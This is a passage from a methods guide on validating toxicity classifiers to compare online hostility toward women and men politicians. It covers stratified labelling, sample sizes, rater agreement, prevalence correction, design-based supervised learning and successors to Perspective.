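*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes two ways to choose how many replies to label from each score band. A team can label the same number from every band. For example, a study of a million replies to women might label 1,000 from each of three bands. With Neyman allocation, the team labels more replies from bands that are large or that mix hostile and harmless replies.

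| Score | Replies | Labelled | Hostile among them | Replies each label stands for | Estimated hostile replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 800,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 160,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 160 | 4,000 |
| 0.7 and above | 40,000 | 1,000 | 340 | 40 | 13,600 |

The estimates add up to 20,000 hostile replies, a prevalence of 2%. At a threshold of 0.7, recall is 13,600 ÷ 20,000, or 68%, and precision is 34%. The false-positive rate is 26,400 ÷ 980,000, or 2.7%.

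A team that ignored the sampling probabilities would divide 340 by the 368 hostile replies in its sample and report a recall of 92%. That calculation would count the three hostile replies from the lowest band as only three, although they represent 2,400 others.

For the same reason, every reply must have some chance of being selected. Passos and colleagues let a language model discard posts before any human saw them, and they advise anyone extending their corpus to check a random sample of the discarded posts. Keyword searches raise the same problem unless the team also samples replies that contain no keyword.

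### How many replies to label

The number of labels depends on how precisely the team needs to know recall. For a 95% interval of plus or minus e around a recall of R, the number of truly hostile replies needed is

n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) ÷ e²

Estimating a recall near 70% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or about 323 hostile replies, each for women and men. If 2% of replies are hostile, a random sample needs about 16,000 replies per group to include that many. If a quarter of the hostile replies are gendered, they make up 0.5% of all replies, and a random sample needs about 65,000 replies per group to include 323 of them.

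Many studies use much smaller samples. In their study of Reddit communities that discuss AI, Zhang and colleagues used Cochran's formula to calculate how many posts they needed to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points. The result was 382 posts from communities that exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and 384 from general AI communities. This method is standard and reasonable for estimating a share near 50%, but the general sample contained only seven toxic posts, far too few to measure recall.

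Sampling by score band makes the labelling more efficient, though much more so for some measures than for others. These are the approximate margins for 3,000 labelled replies in the invented example:

| Measure | Random sample | 1,000 from each band |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | ±8 points | ±3 points |
| False-positive rate | ±0.6 points | ±0.1 points |
| Recall | ±12 points | ±11 points |

Recall hardly benefits because it depends on the hostile replies that the classifier missed, which are scattered among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. If the 1,000 labelled replies from the lowest band had happened to include no hostile ones, the recall estimate would have been 77%. If they had included six, it would have been 61%. Even with the best division of labels between bands, which puts more than half of them in the lowest band, a margin of 5 points would take about 10,700 labels, about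 a third fewer than a random sample needs.

Score bands help more when few hostile replies score near zero. Polite gendered hostility often does score near zero, as "Climate Barbie" did, so the bands are least useful for measuring it. A team can also sort replies by a second signal, such as a language model's label or a list of known nicknames. Any signal will work if the team has a value for every reply and still samples some replies that the signal doesn't flag.

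### Label with the thread visible, and report agreement

At least two trained raters should label each reply independently, without seeing the classifier's score. They should also read the post that the reply answers, because the same words can be an attack or a defence. Replies to women and men should be mixed in random order, so that if a rater grows stricter or more tired over the weeks, it affects both groups equally.

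The thread usually reveals the target's gender, so a team that also wants labels from raters who don't know it needs a second group, who see the thread with names and pronouns masked.

Agreement between raters shows how far anyone can trust the labels. Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The three raters in Passos and colleagues' study had an observed agreement of 0.895, compared with 0.503 expected by chance. This gives a kappa of (0.895 − 0.503) ÷ (1 − 0.503), or 0.79. Passos and colleagues warn that this kappa is not comparable with others because their sample contained far more misogyny than ordinary posts do.

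Two raters who each call 2% of replies hostile will agree on 96% by chance, so 98% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.5. Toxic posts were so rare in the general AI communities that Zhang and colleagues considered kappa unstable and reported only the raw agreement, 97.7%. Raw agreement is always high for rare events, so a more informative measure is the share of replies called hostile by one rater that the other also called hostile, reported separately for replies to women and to men.

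### Estimate the errors for women and men separately

The team can now calculate precision, recall and the false-positive rate for each group. Each figure should have a confidence interval that works for small samples, such as the Wilson interval that Passos and colleagues used for accuracy. Their best classifier had a recall of 82% on only 90 misogynistic texts, which gives a Wilson interval of 73% to 89%.

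Validation needs separate figures for male and female targets, and it needs more than F1. *Toll of Trolls* gives one F1 for hostility and one for gendered content, across mentions of all legislators. A combined F1 cannot show whether abuse aimed at one sex is harder to detect. Two classifiers with the same F1 can also err in opposite directions, one missing abuse and the other flagging harmless posts. Jarman went further than most by separating hostile from gendered content and having experts check both, so reporting these additional figures would have been a small step.

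The team should also fix the threshold before it compares women and men. If it uses labelled replies to choose the threshold, it should choose on one part of the sample and estimate the error rates on the rest, or the estimates will be too low. The same rule applies to prompts. In a separate task in the same study, which checked the output of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues fixed the prompt before the first run and did not tune it against the human labels.

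### Correct the count

The flagged share is p × R + (1 − p) × F, where p is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − F) ÷ (R − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It fixes the error in the invented example, where a classifier reversed the order of women and men. That classifier had a false-positive rate of 1% for both groups and a recall of 60% for women and 80% for men.

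| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 6.90% | 7.32% |
| Corrected with separate recall | (0.0690 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01) = 10% | (0.0732 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 8% |
| Corrected with a pooled recall of 70% | 0.0590 ÷ 0.69 = 8.6% | 0.0632 ÷ 0.69 = 9.2% |

The separate error rates recover the true figures. The pooled rate makes both estimates look more careful and leaves them in the wrong order.

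A margin of 5 points on recall is narrow enough here to establish whether women or men received more. If recall is between 55% and 65% for women and between 75% and 85% for men, the corrected shares are 9.2% to 10.9% for women and 7.5% to 8.5% for men. With margins of 10 points, the ranges widen to 8.6% to 12.0% for women and 7.1% to 9.2% for men. Because these ranges overlap, the data could not establish who received more.

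Zhang and colleagues' Reddit data illustrate the correction on real posts. The recall and false-positive rates below are calculated from their published error counts.

| Communities | Toxic posts found | Harmless posts flagged | Flagged in all posts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI | 83 of 105 (79%) | 25 of 277 (9.0%) | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| General AI | 5 of 7 (71%) | 7 of 377 (1.9%) | 4.4% | 3.7% |

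The false-positive rate was almost five times as high in the heated communities as in the general ones. Using the pooled rate of 4.9% would have made the corrected share for the general communities negative, since the model flagged only 4.4% of their posts. Correcting each kind of community separately slightly widens the gap between them. The true size of the gap is uncertain, because a recall of 5 out of 7 has an interval from 36% to 92%. In the human-labelled samples alone, the shares were 27.5% for the heated communities and 1.8% for the general ones, a ratio of about 15 to 1, compared with about 8 to 1 after the correction.

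When hostility is rare, the correction also depends heavily on an accurate false-positive rate, as it does for threats.

The correction also makes results at other thresholds useful. This table adds plausible error rates at two more thresholds to the invented example of women and men.

| Threshold | Women: recall, false positives | Men: recall, false positives | Flagged, women | Flagged, men | Corrected, women | Corrected, men |
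|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75%, 3% | 88%, 3% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 60%, 1% | 80%, 1% | 6.9% | 7.3% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 35%, 0.2% | 55%, 0.2% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 10% | 8% |

The uncorrected shares change order between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The corrected shares stay the same because prevalence does not depend on the threshold. If a real study's corrected shares vary with the threshold by more than their intervals allow, its error rates are wrong.

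### Replies collected after the labelling

The correction assumes that the classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate on the labelled sample as on the replies being counted. This holds when the sample is drawn at random from the full collection. It may fail when a team labels replies in March and keeps counting new ones until December.

Wu and Resnick compare two assumptions a team can make about the later months. The first, which the correction formula relies on, is that the distribution of scores stays the same among hostile replies and among harmless ones. The second is that the calibration curve stays the same, so a given score keeps the same probability of hostility.

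The estimated prevalence of hostility can depend heavily on which classifier properties are assumed to stay constant. Suppose 2% of replies are hostile, recall is 70% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The classifier then flags 2.4% of replies. Of the flagged replies, 59% are hostile, compared with 0.6% of the rest. Now suppose the flagged share doubles. If recall and the false-positive rate have stayed the same, prevalence has risen to 5.4%. If the calibration curve has stayed the same, prevalence has risen to 3.4%. Neither assumption is safe for replies to politicians, because a campaign that spreads a new nickname could make both false.

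In 2022, Wu and Resnick applied the framework to comments on news topics, using Perspective scores and crowd labels from August 2021. They estimated that 12.9% of YouTube comments were toxic, compared with 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Different techniques gave a range of estimates for each platform in each week. Wu and Resnick also found that a wrong assumption matters less when the classifier is more accurate. Labelling a fresh sample in each period avoids the problem but costs more.

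### Combining a few labels with many predictions

The formula gives one corrected share per group. Most researchers also want to hold other things constant, such as party or visibility, which requires a regression on individual replies. Classifier labels can mislead a regression even when they are quite accurate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues showed this with 448,000 news comments from Civil Comments. Perspective agreed with the human labels on 92% of them, with an F1 of 0.79, but wrongly flagged comments more often if they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression on Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic. A regression on the human labels showed no such relationship.

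TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that classification errors linked to a variable in the model can push a result in any direction. Researchers often assume that errors can only hide a relationship, but the paper shows that this is true only in simple cases. In a comparison of women and men, the variable of concern is the target's gender.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a method called design-based supervised learning. A team labels a random sample, with known probabilities, and trains a model on those labels to predict what a human would say about any reply, given the classifier's score and facts such as the target's gender. The team predicts each reply with a model trained on other replies, so that the model cannot look good by memorising answers. It then gives every reply a corrected value:

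corrected value = g + (L ÷ π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the model's prediction, Y is the human label (1 for hostile, 0 for harmless) and π is the probability that the team drew the reply. L is 1 if humans labelled the reply and 0 if they did not, so an unlabelled reply keeps its prediction. The team runs its regression on these values instead of the classifier's labels.

The lowest score band in the earlier example shows how the labelled replies correct a bad prediction. Suppose the model gives each of the 800,000 replies a 1% chance of being hostile, more than three times the true share. Its predictions add up to 8,000 hostile replies. For the 1,000 labelled replies, they add up to 10, but the raters found 3. Each labelled reply stands for 800, so the correction is 800 × (3 − 10), or −5,600, and the corrected total is 2,400. If the model had predicted zero for every reply, the total would still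 be 0 + 800 × 3, or 2,400.

So the estimate is right on average however biased the classifier is, even if the bias differs between women and men. The method requires only that the team knows every reply's sampling probability and that none is zero. A better classifier makes the estimate more precise.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. On one set of 500 texts labelled for toxicity, a language model from 2023 got 57% right, and prevalence estimates based on its labels alone were off by 35 percentage points on average. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its 95% intervals contained the truth 94.8% of the time. But its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 from the 100 expert labels alone, so the classifier contributed almost nothing. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was 78% accurate, the method reduced the typical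 error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

Those errors are acceptable only because about half of the texts were positive. If 2% of replies are hostile, a random sample of 100 labeled replies would contain about two hostile ones. The method protects a study from a bad classifier, but it still needs enough hostile examples.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses the same idea. In its simplest form, a team takes the share of all replies that the classifier flags and adds the difference between the human and classifier shares in a random labelled sample. Suppose a classifier flags 6.9% of all replies to women. In a random sample of 2,000, it flags 6.6% and humans call 9.6% hostile, a difference of 3.0 points. The estimate is 6.9 + 3.0, or 9.9%. This is higher than the 9.6% from the human labels alone because the method adjusts for the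 sample having a slightly smaller share of flagged replies than the whole collection.

Another approach is to model the classifier's errors directly. In a misclassification model, the chance of a flag depends on the true label and on variables such as the target's gender. Researchers fit the model to the labelled and unlabelled replies together. For a flagged reply that nobody has labelled, the model gives weight to both possibilities, that the reply is hostile and that the classifier flagged a harmless reply by mistake. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four correction methods in simulations. When the classifier measured the outcome and its errors depended on another variable in the regression, as in a comparison of replies to women and men, only their own misclassification model worked.

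The weak point of a misclassification model is its description of the classifier's errors. If those errors depend on the writer's dialect and the model leaves dialect out, the correction can be wrong with no warning. Design-based supervised learning doesn't need a description of the errors, so it is safer for a team that can draw its own sample of replies to label. A misclassification model is more useful for an existing dataset with no record of how the labelled replies were chosen, though it then depends on those replies being representative after accounting for the variables in the model.

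### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) examines what happens when they are not. Raters tend to mislabel the same difficult texts, so a majority vote does not remove their shared mistakes, and the correction moves the estimate towards the raters' error.

Their remedy has an adjudicator, usually an expert, decide the labels for a random part of the sample after raters have labeled it. The adjudicator sees most of the cases where the raters disagreed and, with a known probability, some where they agreed. The method uses the adjudicator's decisions to correct the raters' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier.

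Chew and Williams tried this on about 116,000 of the Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues had collected, using the combined judgement of a separate panel of crowd workers in place of an expert's. By that standard, logged-in editors' odds of writing a personal attack were about a quarter of other users' odds. In 200 repeated trials, each with a tenth of the comments labelled by two raters, the usual correction gave a figure of about a third, and its 95% intervals never contained the panel-based figure. With panel judgements for a quarter of the labelled comments, the method's estimate was on average almost exactly the panel-based figure. The test shows that the method can recover the panel's judgement, which may itself be wrong.

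Studies of gendered hostility should check replies on which raters agree. If two raters both read "Your little ones must miss you" as kindness, there is no disagreement to send to an expert, and the reply stays labeled harmless. Chew and Williams therefore insist that the adjudicator review some agreed cases. They also show that the method reproduces the adjudicator's bias, so the choice of adjudicator partly defines the concept being measured.

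### Choosing a tool once Perspective closes

Validation matters more than the choice of tool because researchers can use it to correct for a mediocre classifier. But they can't validate a tool that changes or disappears during the study. Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to score their datasets before Perspective closes and to record the date and threshold.

Their own archive of scores for 5.9 million texts lists an identifier, the six attribute scores, the language and the time of each query, but not the texts, which remain with the original datasets. Perspective gives no version number, so the query time is the closest substitute. The archive consists mostly of test sets such as Civil Comments, so it cannot replace the scores of a particular politician's replies. But a team that runs a new classifier on the same texts can compare the new scores with Perspective's and judge whether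 a jump between an old study and a new one comes from the tool.

For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, with the version clearly stated. They prefer human labels where possible, or calibrated open models alongside human labels. A team that uses a language model should publish its prompt and settings. Detoxify can also be downloaded and kept, but according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. For gendered hostility, a fixed copy of an open language model with the study's definition in its prompt is probably a better starting point, because the prompt at least contains the right definition.

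They also list ten requirements for a tool to replace Perspective. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to a study of replies to women and men.

| Requirement | What the tool or its owners should do | Use in such a study |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a version that others can cite | Scores from two elections become comparable |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying | A researcher knows whether polite sexism is in scope |
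| Contextuality | Accept the sender, the target and the preceding posts | Defenders of a politician no longer look like attackers |
| Uncertainty | Return scores that reflect how far people agree | Contested replies are visible as contested |
| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately | Comparisons between countries rest on known error rates |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and outside any company's control | No single firm can end a series of measurements |
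| Transparency | Publish the weights, the training data and details of the raters | Researchers can look for the cause of a gender gap in errors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and record disagreement | Women in politics help to decide what counts |
| Accountability | Let outside auditors test the tool and publish the fixes | Someone checks error rates by the target's gender |
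| Sustainability | Spread the funding over several institutions | The tool still exists at the next election |

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. Projects in neighbouring fields have met some of the others. For example, Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, began inside Meta and moved to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, in 2022. Perspective never had such a transfer. But the ten requirements come from the failures of a single tool, and nobody has yet built or tested a system against them. None of them explicitly requires equal error rates across targets. The requirement for regular audits across demographic groups comes closest, but only if the auditors group replies by recipient as well as by author.

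The requirements also conflict with privacy. A tool that takes in the sender, the target and the conversation holds far more personal data than one that reads a single sentence, and publishing details about the raters exposes them too. Hartmann and colleagues avoided part of the problem by releasing identifiers without texts, but anyone who wants to check a score must then retrieve the original post, which its author may have deleted. Studies of abuse have particular reason for care because their data can lead readers to the worst messages a named woman has received.

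The other objection is cost. Perspective was free, which helps explain why so many people used it. Grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance, and Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what a successor would cost. Validation is also expensive. If two raters each spend a minute per reply reading the thread, labelling 3,000 replies to women and 3,000 to men takes 200 hours in total and gives a margin of error of about 11 points for recall. A campaign group that cannot afford this can still read a random sample of replies to women and report what it finds, with an interval around each share, without claiming that men receive more or less harassment.
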